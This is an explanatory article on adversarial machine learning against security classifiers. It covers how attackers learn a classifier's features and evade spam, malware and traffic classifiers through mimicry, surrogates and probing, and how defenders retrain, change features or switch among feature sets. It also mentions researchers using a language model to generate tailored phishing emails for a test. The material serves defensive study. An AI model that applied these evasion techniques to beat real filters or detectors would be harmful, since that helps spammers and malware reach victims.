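# Changing a classifier's features to defeat an adversary who has learned them: protection, re-analysis costs and new blind spots

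## What are a classifier's features, and why would a defender change them?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. Security teams use classifiers to find spam among emails, malware (software written to do harm) among files, and forbidden jobs among the workloads on shared computers. A classifier sorts each item using a list of measurements, called features, which usually cover only a small part of what could be measured. Anyone who learns which features it uses can try to build a malicious item with measurements like those of a harmless one, and the defender can respond by changing the features. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such contests, to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping the text readable.

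### An email filter with two features

A small email filter's raw data might be the stored messages and whatever the mail provider knows about the accounts that sent them. Feature extraction turns each message into numbers. This filter extracts two features, the number of links in the message and the age of the sender's account in days. Extraction leaves out everything else, including the wording, and no later step can recover it.

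Then comes training. The defender collects old messages that people have labelled as spam or harmless and runs a learning algorithm, which searches for a rule that reproduces those labels as well as it can. Suppose it arrives at this one:

score = links − (account age ÷ 100)

The filter blocks any message that scores above 2. Links push the score up and a long-standing account pulls it down.

Such a rule makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless message that the filter blocks, such as a new employee's first email, which has four links and comes from a three-day-old account. A false negative is a spam message that the filter lets through. Spam from a hijacked ten-year-old account will get through almost regardless of how many links it has.

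A spammer sends a message with six links from an account opened ten days ago. It scores 5.9, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer knows both features, they can move all six offers onto a single web page, link to that page once, and buy an account opened 400 days ago. The new message scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the filter lets it through even though it promotes the same six offers.

In a mimicry attack, the adversary alters a malicious item until its feature values resemble those of harmless ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from intrusion detection. A detector named stide examined system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) in short windows and raised an alarm at sequences that never occur in normal use. Attackers who knew the window's length rewrote two exploits so that the shortest abnormal sequence was longer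 than the window, which made every window look normal.

The defender of the email filter can add a feature, such as the share of a message's recipients who have never written to the sender. Suppose training leaves the two old weights unchanged and adds ten points times that share to the message's score.

| Message | Links | Account age (days) | Strangers among recipients | Score with two features | Score with three features |
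|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's report | 2 | 900 | 20% | −7 (passes) | −5 (passes) |
| Shop's newsletter to customers | 1 | 400 | 30% | −3 (passes) | 0 (passes) |
| New employee's first email | 4 | 3 | 0% | 4.0 (blocked) | 4.0 (blocked) |
| Conference invitation | 2 | 500 | 100% | −3 (passes) | 7 (blocked) |
| Spam, first version | 6 | 10 | 100% | 5.9 (blocked) | 15.9 (blocked) |
| Spam, disguised | 1 | 400 | 100% | −3 (passes) | 7 (blocked) |
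| Spam from a hijacked account | 6 | 3,650 | 10% | −30.5 (passes) | −29.5 (passes) |

The disguised spam's score rises from −3 to 7. However, the filter now blocks a legitimate conference invitation that it used to let through, and the change doesn't help against the hijacked account, whose messages go mostly to people who already know its owner.

This feature is more useful than, say, the number of exclamation marks because a spammer can delete exclamation marks in a second but cannot easily get thousands of strangers to write in. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for fake accounts on Facebook. An attacker controls how many friend requests a fake account sends but has little control over how many the account's friends send.

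### How much the adversary knows

So far the spammer has known the features, but what the defender should do next depends a good deal on how the spammer learned them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the three usual levels of attacker knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit items and read the answers, but knows little or nothing else. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole system, including its parameters and training data. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and the most important case for features is an attacker who knows the feature set but doesn't have the trained model.

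A spammer can learn a lot about a filter from its answers alone. Suppose the spammer opens a mailbox behind the filter and sends it test messages, adding one link at a time. A message from a ten-day-old account passes with two links but not three, and one from a 400-day-old account passes with six but not seven. After ten messages, the spammer has learned that 390 extra days of account age allow four extra links, or about 98 days per link, which is close to the true figure of 100. Reverse engineering means working out a classifier's features or decision rule from its answers or from stolen material.

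The adversary may not need to learn the full rule. Huang and colleagues showed that, for a broad family of classifiers, an attacker can search directly for an item that passes and differs little from the one they wanted to send, without reconstructing the boundary. Under common measures of that difference, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. They also explain why real attacks are harder. A filter that uses every word as a feature may have hundreds of thousands of features, which makes even a polynomial number of queries impractical. Spammers also have to submit actual emails, and it is not always obvious how to write one that produces a given set of feature values.

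Every successful attack, even a "black-box" one, requires some knowledge of the features. The spammer above varied links and account age because they had guessed that these were worth varying. Biggio and Roli give an example from malware, where padding a file with code that never runs does not affect the output of a detector that watches what the program does when it runs. An attacker who has no idea what kind of thing the detector measures cannot change its output at all. The levels differ in how much of this knowledge the attacker must guess.

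An adversary who knows the feature set can collect several thousand emails, compute the same two features and train their own filter, called a surrogate. They can test disguises on the surrogate without sending anything to the defender, and disguises that beat it often beat the original. An adversary who knows the whole model doesn't need a surrogate. They can calculate from the formula that a message from a 400-day-old account passes with at most six links, so even the first message they send will pass.

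### Retraining, changing, switching

What can the defender do once disguised messages start getting through?

The simplest response is retraining, in which the defender labels the disguised messages as spam and fits the classifier again on these new examples with the same features. Sometimes that is enough, but here the disguised spam and the shop's newsletter both have one link and an account age of 400 days, so any rule that uses only those two features must block both or neither. (The literature calls this data nullification when an adversary brings it about on purpose for every current feature.) Even where retraining improves the boundary, the adversary still knows that links and account age matter, and can find the new boundary with another ten test messages.

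A feature change goes further. The defender replaces, adds or removes features, such as the share of strangers in the table, and trains a classifier on the new set. This makes part of the spammer's knowledge out of date. Their surrogate lacks the new feature, so its outputs no longer predict the filter's.

Feature switching means preparing several feature sets, each with its own trained classifier, and moving among them at random or on a schedule. One spam filter might use links and account age, while another might use the sending server's location and the share of recipients who are strangers to the sender. A spammer who has tuned a message to evade one filter cannot be sure which filter will check it.

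### Is a secret feature set a key?

Changing and switching both rely on the adversary not knowing something, and security engineers have long distrusted that kind of reliance. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that only the key should need to be secret, so that it does no harm if the enemy steals the rest of the system. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Another requirement is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) reads the two together as advice that any security system should have few secrets, which should be easy to replace.

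Relying on a hidden design for security is disparagingly called security by obscurity. It does offer some protection, because an attacker must first find out how the system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) acknowledge this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they criticize systems that have little other protection.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a usable test for legitimate secrets that can be applied to a feature set. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an adversary who queries the system should be unable to extract it.

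A fixed set of secret features is hard to replace and hard to keep secret. A computer can generate a new cipher key in well under a second, whereas new features need somebody to think of them, compute them over the stored data, and train and test the classifier again, which can take a great deal of work. Every verdict also reveals a little about the features, as the verdicts on the ten test messages did, and an attacker can guess many features without any queries. Huang and colleagues accept that a defender may manage to hide specialised features, but warn that some features are standard for a given task and that an attacker can often approximate unusual ones with simpler ones. For reasons like these, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) treats the assumption of unknown features as security by obscurity, and notes that evaluations often assume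 the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

Switching between feature sets fares better. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness as a proper secret if the system draws it afresh for each decision and the defence still works when the adversary knows the odds. A defender could publish the whole list of feature sets, draw one at random for each message, and satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle in spirit. But the random choice acts as the key, and it has few possible values. With four equally likely feature sets, the adversary guesses right one time in four, whereas a 128-bit cipher key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. An adversary also doesn't need to guess if the same message can get past the classifier under all four sets.

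*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) recommends hiding only a few informative features, by leaving them out of training so that probing cannot show that they matter. It argues that this does not directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle because the adversary may know that the features exist. This does defeat probing, but it seems to give little protection against an adversary with their own labelled collection of mail, who can work out which features separate spam from honest mail without touching the defender's classifier.

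### The arms race

In practice, most defenders have changed features because the old ones stopped working, not for secrecy. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this a reactive arms race. The adversary studies the classifier and finds a way past it. The designer studies the new attacks and then retrains the classifier, adds features that can detect the attacks, or does both, after which the adversary starts again.

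Spam filter designers have changed features several times as spammers learned to evade them. Early filters looked for suspicious words, so spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began putting the text inside images, where filters that relied on word features could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders switched to low-level visual features. Image spam declined after that, but Biggio and Roli note that spammers kept inventing other tricks.

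Facebook's engineers learned from the same experience to prefer the features that are hardest for an attacker to change, even over features that are more accurate on today's data. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe how phishers (fraudsters who trick people into giving up passwords) sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. Once text filters caught these, the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting tags and images. Facebook then added features based on users' spam reports and on the internet addresses the messages came from. Attackers could still get around the address features, but only by routing their traffic through networks of other people's infected machines. The engineers also value speed, and would rather have a filter with 2% false positives today, while an attack touches 1,000 users, than one with 1% tomorrow, when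 it touches 100,000.

Xu and colleagues applied that rule about as fully as anyone has with their friend-of-friends features. Their system computes more than 20,000 features per account from the accounts around it. It ran at Facebook for over two years and achieved an estimated 27% reduction in the abusive accounts that other defences had missed. The team found no sign during its evaluation that attackers had adapted.

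Defenders can misjudge which features are hard to forge, however. In 2011 Huang and colleagues wrote that a spammer cannot control the information that mail servers add to a message in transit. D-Fence, a later phishing detector, relied heavily on one piece of that information, the number of "Received" lines in an email. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *PiMRef* that an attacker can easily manipulate those lines. They had a language model write 14,672 phishing emails, each tailored to the public profile of one of 681 researchers. D-Fence caught none of them, and SpamAssassin, a widely used rule-based filter, caught 22.

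PiMRef, the researchers' own detector, instead extracts the organisation that the sender claims to represent, looks up that organisation's real email domains, and raises an alarm if the sender's domain is not among them and the email asks the reader to do something. It caught 86% of the tailored emails, with false positives on 1.2% of a standard set of harmless mail. Old training data cannot explain the gap between PiMRef and D-Fence, since both learned from the same old corpus. One version of HelpHed, a rival detector, caught 96% of the tailored emails but also blocked 15% of the harmless mail. When the researchers had a language model reorder the parts of 500 of the phishing emails, HelpHed's detection rate fell to under 2%, while PiMRef's fell only to 81%.

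The new measurement has its own gaps. It cannot flag a hijacked account that sends email from the right domain, and it has nothing to check when an email names no organisation. Liu and colleagues expect readers to trust such vague emails less.

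## What does an adversary gain by knowing the features, and when does retraining stop helping?

An attacker may know a classifier's features, its training data, its learning algorithm, or some combination of these. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) measured how much each kind of knowledge helped against PDFrate, a public website that scanned PDF files for malware. An attacker who knew two-thirds of the features and nothing else did nearly as well as one who also had the training data and the algorithm.

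### A PDF scanner with published features

PDFrate computed 202 features from each file, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. It passed these to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which voted on whether the file was malicious. The file's score was the percentage of trees that voted yes.

The designers had described 135 of the features in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those 135 and found they could alter 68 of them without breaking the malware, by adding content that PDF readers ignored but PDFrate counted. They could set 35 of the 68 to almost any value but could only increase the other 33.

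They started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training, which should have made the files harder to disguise. All but three initially scored 100%. The researchers then tried two attacks. In the mimicry attack, they copied as many feature values as they could from a harmless file. They did this with 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that a classifier on their own computer scored as least malicious. In the surrogate attack, they adjusted each file's features step by step to lower its score on a surrogate of PDFrate, while staying close to the values of real harmless files. They prepared everything offline and sent PDFrate only the finished files.

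| What the attacker knew | More successful attack | Median PDFrate score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Surrogate | about 33% |
| Features and algorithm | Mimicry (only one tried) | 37% |
| Features and training data | Surrogate | 29% |
| Features, algorithm and training data | Mimicry (only one tried) | 28% |

The attacker appears worse off after learning the algorithm because of how the researchers set up the test. The surrogate attack needs a score that changes smoothly, but a random forest's score moves in jumps, so an attacker who copied the random forest could use only mimicry. Mimicry with knowledge of the features alone had lowered the median only to 42%.

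PDFrate's designers published no cut-off score above which a file counted as malicious. With a cut-off of 50%, about three-quarters or more of the disguised files would have passed in every test except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features.

The attacker didn't need a good surrogate either. Without PDFrate's training data, Šrndić and Laskov trained one on malicious files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and on PDFs they found through Google. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, yet disguising files well enough to evade it still cut PDFrate's median score by two-thirds.

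Šrndić and Laskov conclude that PDFrate was weak mainly because attackers knew its features. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't quite test it, because all four of their attackers knew the features. They left out attackers without that knowledge because they knew of no technique such attackers could use. Their results show that the training data and the algorithm add little once an attacker has the features. The results are weaker evidence of how much secrecy would have helped PDFrate, although hiding a third of the features wasn't enough. They recommend either hiding a "critical mass" of the features or choosing features that reflect the malicious behaviour rather than side effects that an attacker can fake.

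### Training against the wrong attack

PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had anticipated a similar attack, in which the attacker gives the most important features random values typical of harmless files. Their defence, which Šrndić and Laskov call vaccination, was to alter some of the malicious training files in the same way so that the classifier would learn to recognise the disguise.

When researchers reproduced vaccination, it worked very well against the attack the designers had imagined. But it gave no protection against the mimicry attack, and detection accuracy fell below 10%. When the researchers vaccinated the classifier with mimicry files instead, it resisted mimicry.

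Vaccination is a form of retraining that helps the classifier recognise the disguises in its training set. A malicious file with ten randomised features has quite different feature values from one with dozens of values copied from a single real document. Training on the first kind apparently did almost nothing to help the classifier detect the second.

The designers had also prepared for an attack that, on real files, had little effect even on an unvaccinated classifier. They had tested it by changing lists of feature values, without building the PDFs that would produce those values. When Šrndić and Laskov built the PDFs, they found that they could alter only five of the ten most important features, and that changing one feature disturbed others. For instance, a longer author name makes the file bigger, which changes the relative position of everything in it.

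### Seven generations of retraining

Vaccination worked when the defender had examples of the right attack, so why not wait for each new attack and add examples of it to the training data?

In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues tried this over several rounds with hardware malware detectors, which look for malware in low-level measurements of processor activity. Their data came from 3,000 malware programs and 554 ordinary Windows programs, including browsers, text editors and system tools. They considered three types of feature: the mix of instructions a program executes, the distances between the memory addresses it uses, and counts of processor events such as taken branches. Each detector collected one type over a fixed window, typically 10,000 instructions, and then gave a verdict of malware or not.

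The attacker in this study had a machine with a similar detector and could run programs on it to see the verdicts, but did not know the feature type or the window length. To find the window length, the researchers trained surrogates at eight lengths from 5,000 to 19,000 instructions, using the detector's verdicts as labels. The surrogates agreed with the detector most often at 10,000, the correct length. The same method identified the correct feature type, and with both settings right, a surrogate could match the detector without error.

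The attacker had a list of three candidate feature types that included the right one. An attacker can use queries to pick the true feature from a list, but this experiment doesn't show that queries can reveal a feature the attacker has never thought of. If a defender changes to another feature that any expert would have listed, the attacker should be able to find it with the same procedure.

The researchers used the surrogate to choose instructions to add to the malware. These did not affect what the malware did but shifted its measurements towards those of ordinary programs. Most of the malware then got past a simple linear detector, which adds up weighted features much as the email filter did, and ran about 10% slower. Adding randomly chosen instructions did not help, so the attack depended on the surrogate.

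Retraining the linear detector on the disguised malware helped it catch more of that malware but made it miss more of the undisguised kind. A linear detector has to divide the classes with a flat boundary, and no flat boundary separated ordinary programs from both kinds of malware. A neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, caught both kinds after retraining and misclassified no more ordinary programs than before.

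The researchers then reverse-engineered the retrained network and evaded it again. They repeated the cycle, each time adding the disguised malware from earlier generations to the training set. Each new detector would catch the previous generation's disguises but miss the current ones.

Khasawneh and colleagues had expected this to end in one of two ways. Either the network would lose its ability to classify, or its boundary would become so tight that malware could no longer get past. After seven generations, the network could no longer separate malware from ordinary programs. (Their text calls this the second outcome, but what they describe is plainly the first.)

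One of their two explanations is that the feature was not informative enough, so an attacker could make malware look like an ordinary program on that measurement. In that case, no classifier using the feature would have done better. To succeed, though, the attacker had to add more instructions to the malware in each generation, and a spammer or click fraudster who needs speed may eventually find it too slow to be worth running.

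The other explanation is that the classes were still separable but the network could no longer represent the complicated boundary between them, just as the linear detector had failed after one round. This is a serious possibility because the network was tiny, with one hidden layer that had only as many units as there were features.

If the feature is the problem, the defender needs a new one, but if the network is the problem, a larger network might be enough. Training a much larger network on the seventh generation's data would have helped to show which explanation is right. Khasawneh and colleagues instead built a detector that switches at random among several feature sets.

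### Errors that retraining can and cannot remove

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) expresses the difference between a bad decision boundary and bad features as a formula.

Take 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and a filter that knows only whether a message has few or many links and whether the account is old or new. At first, nobody sends messages with many links from old accounts, so the filter has no examples of them. Suppose it happens to let them through. It passes messages with few links from old accounts and blocks those with many links from new accounts. (For simplicity, nobody uses the fourth combination.)

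Spammers now change 300 of their messages. They can buy old accounts and either keep the many links or cut them.

| Situation | Few links, old account | Many links, new account | Many links, old account | Errors of old filter | Errors of best retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 480 harmless, 20 spam | 20 harmless, 480 spam | none | 40 | 40 |
| Spammers buy old accounts | 480 harmless, 20 spam | 20 harmless, 180 spam | 300 spam | 340 | 40 |
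| Spammers also cut the links | 480 harmless, 320 spam | 20 harmless, 180 spam | none | 340 | 340 |

Both attacks raise the old filter's error rate from 4% to 34%. If the spammers only bought old accounts, retraining solves the problem completely, because the filter learns to block a combination that no harmless message uses. If they also cut the links, retraining doesn't help, because the filter has to treat all 800 messages in the first column alike. Passing them causes 320 errors, and blocking them causes 480. If the spammers had disguised all 480 messages, that column would hold 480 harmless messages and 500 spam, and the filter with the fewest errors would block nearly all harmless mail.

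The irreducible error, or Bayes error, is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given set of features. Adding a feature can lower it. Suppose the defender adds a third feature, the share of recipients who are strangers to the sender, and that in the first column this share is low for 460 of the 480 harmless messages and high for 300 of the 320 spam messages. A filter trained on all three features can bring the total down to 60 errors, or 6%.

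Maiorca and colleagues divide the damage from an attack into two parts:

feature vulnerability = best possible error after the attack − best possible error before it

learning vulnerability = old classifier's error after the attack − best possible error after it

When the spammers only buy old accounts, the feature vulnerability is 0 and the learning vulnerability is 30 percentage points. When they also cut the links, the feature vulnerability is 30 points and the learning vulnerability is 0. Real attacks will usually involve both kinds of vulnerability. Retraining can remove at most the learning vulnerability, and only if the algorithm can find the better boundary.

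### How far Flash malware overlapped with harmless files

Maiorca and colleagues tested the idea on Flash, then a common format for web animations and games. They collected 2,209 malicious and 4,426 harmless files and built a detector that counted elements such as images, sounds and calls to built-in functions. Their simulated attacker could only add elements, since removing anything might break the malware. After 100 additions, the attacks evaded every version of the support vector machine, a common type of classifier. A random forest still caught 40% of them, though perhaps only because the attacker had designed the additions to evade a different model.

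The researchers also retrained two of their classifiers on 3,000 disguised files, but this helped very little against a fresh attack. To see why, they estimated how much the disguised files overlapped with harmless ones, using a measure that sets an upper limit on the irreducible error. After 100 additions, that limit had risen by 7.6 percentage points. When the attacker targeted the retrained classifier instead, it rose by 13.1 points, because retraining had pushed the attacker to imitate harmless files more closely.

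Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the detector needs additional features, because an attacker could hide every sign of malware that the existing ones captured. The evidence points that way, but the overlap seems to have been partial. The limit rose by 13 points, whereas going from complete separation to complete overlap would raise it by 50, and the estimate relies on a strong simplifying assumption about how feature values are distributed. They also report that adding the disguised files to the training data barely affected performance on normal files, which they attribute to the disguised files still being considerably different from harmless ones. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two had become indistinguishable. Some of what the retrained classifiers missed may have been due to learning vulnerability that a better algorithm or more training examples could have reduced.

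Retraining on simulated attacks helped with real malware. Maiorca and colleagues trained classifiers on malicious files from before 2016 and tested them on 787 that first appeared in 2016. Adding simulated attacks to the training set raised detection from 69.5% to 85.1% for a support vector machine and from 65.7% to 75% for a random forest. Most new malware is a variation on old malware, and its makers usually don't tailor it to evade a particular detector.

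### Data nullification

In the worst case, a malicious item matches harmless items on every current feature. Kantchelian and colleagues named this data nullification in 2013. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* explains it with two yes-or-no features. The harmless training example has both features, the malicious one has neither, and the classifier accepts anything with at least one.

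An attacker can therefore get in with an item that has only feature A, only feature B, or both. If the item has only one of the features, the defender can start requiring the other. If it has both, it is identical to the harmless example and no new rule will help. An attacker who picks among the three at random will choose an item the defender can't block one time in three.

If the classifier had required both features from the start, it would have been harder to beat, since only one of the four possible items would get through instead of three. But that item is identical to the harmless example, so the defender couldn't fix even the first successful attack by retraining.

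In one of the same paper's experiments on this trade-off, classifiers had to distinguish people from bots by their mouse movements. A strict classifier, which accepted only items close to the human examples, let through 88% of attacks, while an ordinary classifier let through 99%. But 23% of the attacks on the strict classifier fell within the range of the human examples, compared with 1% for the ordinary one. That looks like a bad trade for the defender. On artificial data with ten features, however, strictness cut the attacks' success rate from 99% to 4%, and most defenders would accept some risk of a harder recovery in return.

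To recover from data nullification, the defender must find new features and collect new training data, which takes time and money. The defender may also be slow to notice the attack. Some monitoring systems raise an alarm when incoming items start to look different from the training data, but the adversary's items don't look different, so the defender may have to learn about the attack from its victims.

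### Retraining compared with changing what is measured

None of the experiments so far compared repeated retraining with a change of features on the same attack, though *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) comes close. It studies classifiers that identify the application behind an encrypted internet connection. These classifiers cannot read the contents, so they use the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets (the small units in which data travels).

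The classifier's owner here is a censor who blocks some applications, and the adversary is someone trying to use them. The technical problem is the same as in malware detection, though many readers will want this adversary to win. The program NetGuise disguises a blocked connection as an allowed one. It can make packets larger or delay them, but it cannot shrink them, send them earlier or change their direction. The researchers trained it against surrogate classifiers, without letting it query the censor's.

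They measure its success in two ways. Targeted success is the share of connections that the classifier assigns to the allowed application NetGuise was imitating. Untargeted success is the share that it assigns to any application other than the true one. The share that gets past the censor should lie somewhere between the two figures. Suppose NetGuise disguises a blocked internet call as video streaming. If the classifier labels it as chat and the censor allows chat, the call gets through but counts as a targeted failure. If the classifier mistakes it for another blocked application, the censor still blocks it, but it counts as an untargeted success.

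Wu and colleagues ran four rounds of retraining on data from encrypted tunnels. In each round, the censor trained a new classifier on the original data plus disguised connections from the previous round, and the researchers then trained NetGuise afresh to beat it.

| Rounds of retraining | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 63.8% |
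| 3 | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 55.5% |

Retraining helped, but by less each time. Targeted success fell by 19.6 percentage points in the first round and by only 3.3 in the fourth. If the gains kept shrinking by about half, targeted success would level off at around 40%, though four rounds are too few to be confident of that. The censor used only the latest round's disguises, and might have done better by also keeping earlier ones, as the defender in the 2017 hardware study did. Wu and colleagues warn that a censor who keeps tightening the boundary risks blocking more legitimate traffic.

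They then changed what the classifier measured instead of retraining it. In the table, the score for undisguised traffic is the macro-F1 score, an average over application types. It falls with both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| What the classifier measures | Score on undisguised traffic | NetGuise's targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Size, direction and timing of 30 packets | 97.2 | 82.4% |
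| The same for 50 packets | 98.8 | 43.6% |
| The same for 100 packets | 97.7 | 26.1% |
| Direction and timing only | 62.1 | 42.3% |
| Direction only | 41.5 | 2.7% |

Looking at 20 more packets reduced NetGuise's success as much as four rounds of retraining did, and looking at 70 more reduced it much further. Accuracy on undisguised traffic didn't fall. But the censor has to wait longer before deciding and keep more data on every open connection, which matters at the scale of a national network.

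Removing the features that NetGuise can change is much less attractive. NetGuise's targeted success rate is only 2.7% against a classifier that uses direction alone, because NetGuise cannot alter a packet's direction and a disguised connection therefore looks identical to the original. The remaining successes must be connections that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. But the classifier scores only 41.5, so it makes many mistakes, and targeted success counts only those that assign a connection to the imitated application. A censor using this classifier would be hard to fool deliberately but would still let blocked traffic through by accident.

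All these tests used a version of NetGuise that sees the whole 30-packet sequence before it changes anything, which is impossible on a live connection. When NetGuise had to decide how to change each packet without seeing later ones, its average targeted success against classifiers that had not adapted was 33.2% on the tunnel data and 5.6% on mobile traffic, compared with about 82% on both when it could see the whole sequence. The figures after retraining are therefore closer to a worst case for a censor than to what one would face today.

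The comparison also favours the longer window. In the retraining test, the researchers retrained NetGuise after each of the censor's moves, but when the censor watched 50 or 100 packets, NetGuise still disguised only the first 30. An adversary who found out about the change would presumably start disguising the later packets too.

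## How does a defender switch among feature sets?

When the censor in the NetGuise study started looking at more packets, NetGuise's success fell sharply, but probably only until its users noticed the change. A defender who has prepared several feature sets can then switch again, or can switch continually so that the adversary has no fixed feature set to study. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) describe the core of this method for spam and malware filters in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*. The defender randomly divides the features into subsets, trains one classifier on each, and schedules which classifier is active at any time.

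A complete procedure needs a few more steps:

1. Collect candidate features. For the email filter, these might include the number of links, the age of the account, the location of the sending server, the share of recipients who are strangers to the sender, and the hour of sending.
2. Divide them into sets that reveal different things about a message.
3. Train a classifier on each set and test it alone, since it will sometimes be the only thing between a spammer and an inbox. Drop any set whose classifier is too weak.
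4. Choose a switching rule, which fixes how often the system switches and how likely it is to pick each set.
5. Protect the choice, so that nobody outside can predict or observe which set is active.
6. Retire any set that the adversary has worked out, and replace it if possible.

A single filter with all five features would usually be more accurate on ordinary spam than classifiers that each use only some of them, although a spammer would have more time to study it. Khasawneh and colleagues calculate the loss of accuracy for a system that picks among its detectors with equal probability. Before any attack, the system's accuracy is the average of its detectors' accuracies. If three detectors are right 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, switching among them is right 90% of the time, five points less than always using the best one.

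### Why the sets have to differ

Suppose one filter uses the number of links and the age of the account, while another uses the number of websites the links lead to and the days since the account's first message. The filters share no features, but a spammer who puts all the offers on one web page and buys an old account beats both, so switching between them achieves nothing.

Mutual information measures this kind of overlap. It is the amount, in bits, that learning one quantity reveals on average about another. For two features X and Y,

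I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values, where p(x, y) is how often the two values occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. If the features are unrelated, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Two yes-or-no features that are each "yes" for half of all messages share 1 bit if they always agree, 0.53 bits if they agree 90% of the time, and 0.19 bits if they agree 75% of the time. The same formula works for whole feature sets, with x and y standing for complete lists of values.

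*A Moving Target Approach to Enhancing Machine Learning-Based Malware Defense* (Yan, 2016), presented at a meeting of US National Science Foundation grant holders, describes a project the foundation funded to build malware classifiers on this principle. According to the project's abstract on CPS-VO, a website for security researchers, the method keeps changing the features used for training. It picks them by a random walk (a path on which chance decides each step) so that the features of different classifiers have low mutual information. An adversary who has worked out one classifier should then learn little about the next.

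Kucuk and Yan (2020) later took the attacker's side in *Deceiving Portable Executable Malware Classifiers into Targeted Misclassification with Practical Adversarial Samples*. They built three classifiers that sort Windows malware into families. One used the mix of machine instructions in a program's code, another the Windows functions the program imports, and the third the system calls it makes while running. A switching defender would want about this much variety. Kucuk and Yan altered the source code of one malicious program to make each classifier assign it to a family of their choice. They succeeded 75% of the time against the instruction classifier, 83% against the import classifier and 92% against the system-call classifier. Each kind of feature was therefore weak by itself, but they attacked the classifiers separately, and a switching defender would need to know whether one version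 of the program could fool all three.

Minimizing mutual information between feature sets is also an imperfect goal, because two good features have to overlap somewhat if both track whether a message is spam. If half of all mail is spam, and each of two features matches the true label 90% of the time with independent mistakes, they share 0.32 bits. As long as the mistakes stay independent, the features can share zero bits only if one of them is useless. The defender needs low mutual information among messages of the same class, so that a spam message that happens to look harmless on one set still has the usual chance of looking suspicious on another.

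Even that describes only the mail already collected. Two features that are unrelated in old mail may still change together when a spammer makes a single edit. For example, moving the offers onto a web page shortens a message and reduces its number of links.

A more direct check is to count the mistakes of one classifier that the others would avoid. *Hydra* (Propp and Zahedi, 2026) did this for eleven malware detectors that count different events inside a processor. The best detector counted branches, where a program chooses between two paths, and the processor's wrong guesses about which path the program would take. Another detector counted the same two events plus two more, and it correctly classified only 9% of the samples that the best detector got wrong. A detector that shared no events with the best one, and instead counted events in the data cache and in the translation of memory addresses,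 correctly classified 88% of them, though it was less accurate overall. Nobody had disguised these programs, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen under attack.

### How often to use each set

The simplest rule is to pick a feature set uniformly at random. Colbaugh and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the attacker keeps adapting without seeing which classifier is active. They prove that uniform random switching is the best strategy if the attacker adapts well or if all the classifiers are equally good, and that it remains nearly the best as those conditions are relaxed.

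A defender might switch between two spam filters, A and B. A spammer can tailor a message to get past either filter, but the other may still block it. B blocks 80% of messages tailored to A, and A blocks 95% of those tailored to B. If the defender uses A for 80% of messages, the spammer tailors everything to A, and the defender blocks only 16%. With an even split, the spammer still does best by targeting A, but the defender blocks 40%. The ideal split uses A for about 46% of messages and blocks 43%, only about three percentage points more than the even split.

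Colbaugh and colleagues tracked the five most important features in each of six collections of spam, phishing and malware gathered over time. In 28 of the 30 cases, malicious items moved towards the values typical of harmless ones. This is a sensible way to adapt, but the result doesn't show that attackers adapt quickly or find the best disguise. A companion paper, *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2013), reports that its switching strategy outperformed standard static methods in two case studies.

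Defenders may favour their most accurate classifier so heavily that they hardly switch at all. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026), in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, found an example in StratDef, a system that chooses models and their probabilities to suit the expected threat. In one configuration for strong and frequent attacks, StratDef used the same model 98.6% of the time and had only one alternative, which an adversary could ignore with almost no loss.

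How often a defender should switch depends partly on what the classifier examines. An email has to get past the filter only once, so the defender draws a classifier once per message. A program may run for hours, and a hardware detector can switch many times during the run. The University of California's *Adversarial Resilient Malware Detector Based on Randomization*, for instance, can reset its settings at millisecond intervals. If a detector draws a classifier every 10 milliseconds, it makes 6,000 draws while a program runs for a minute and will use every classifier in the pool.

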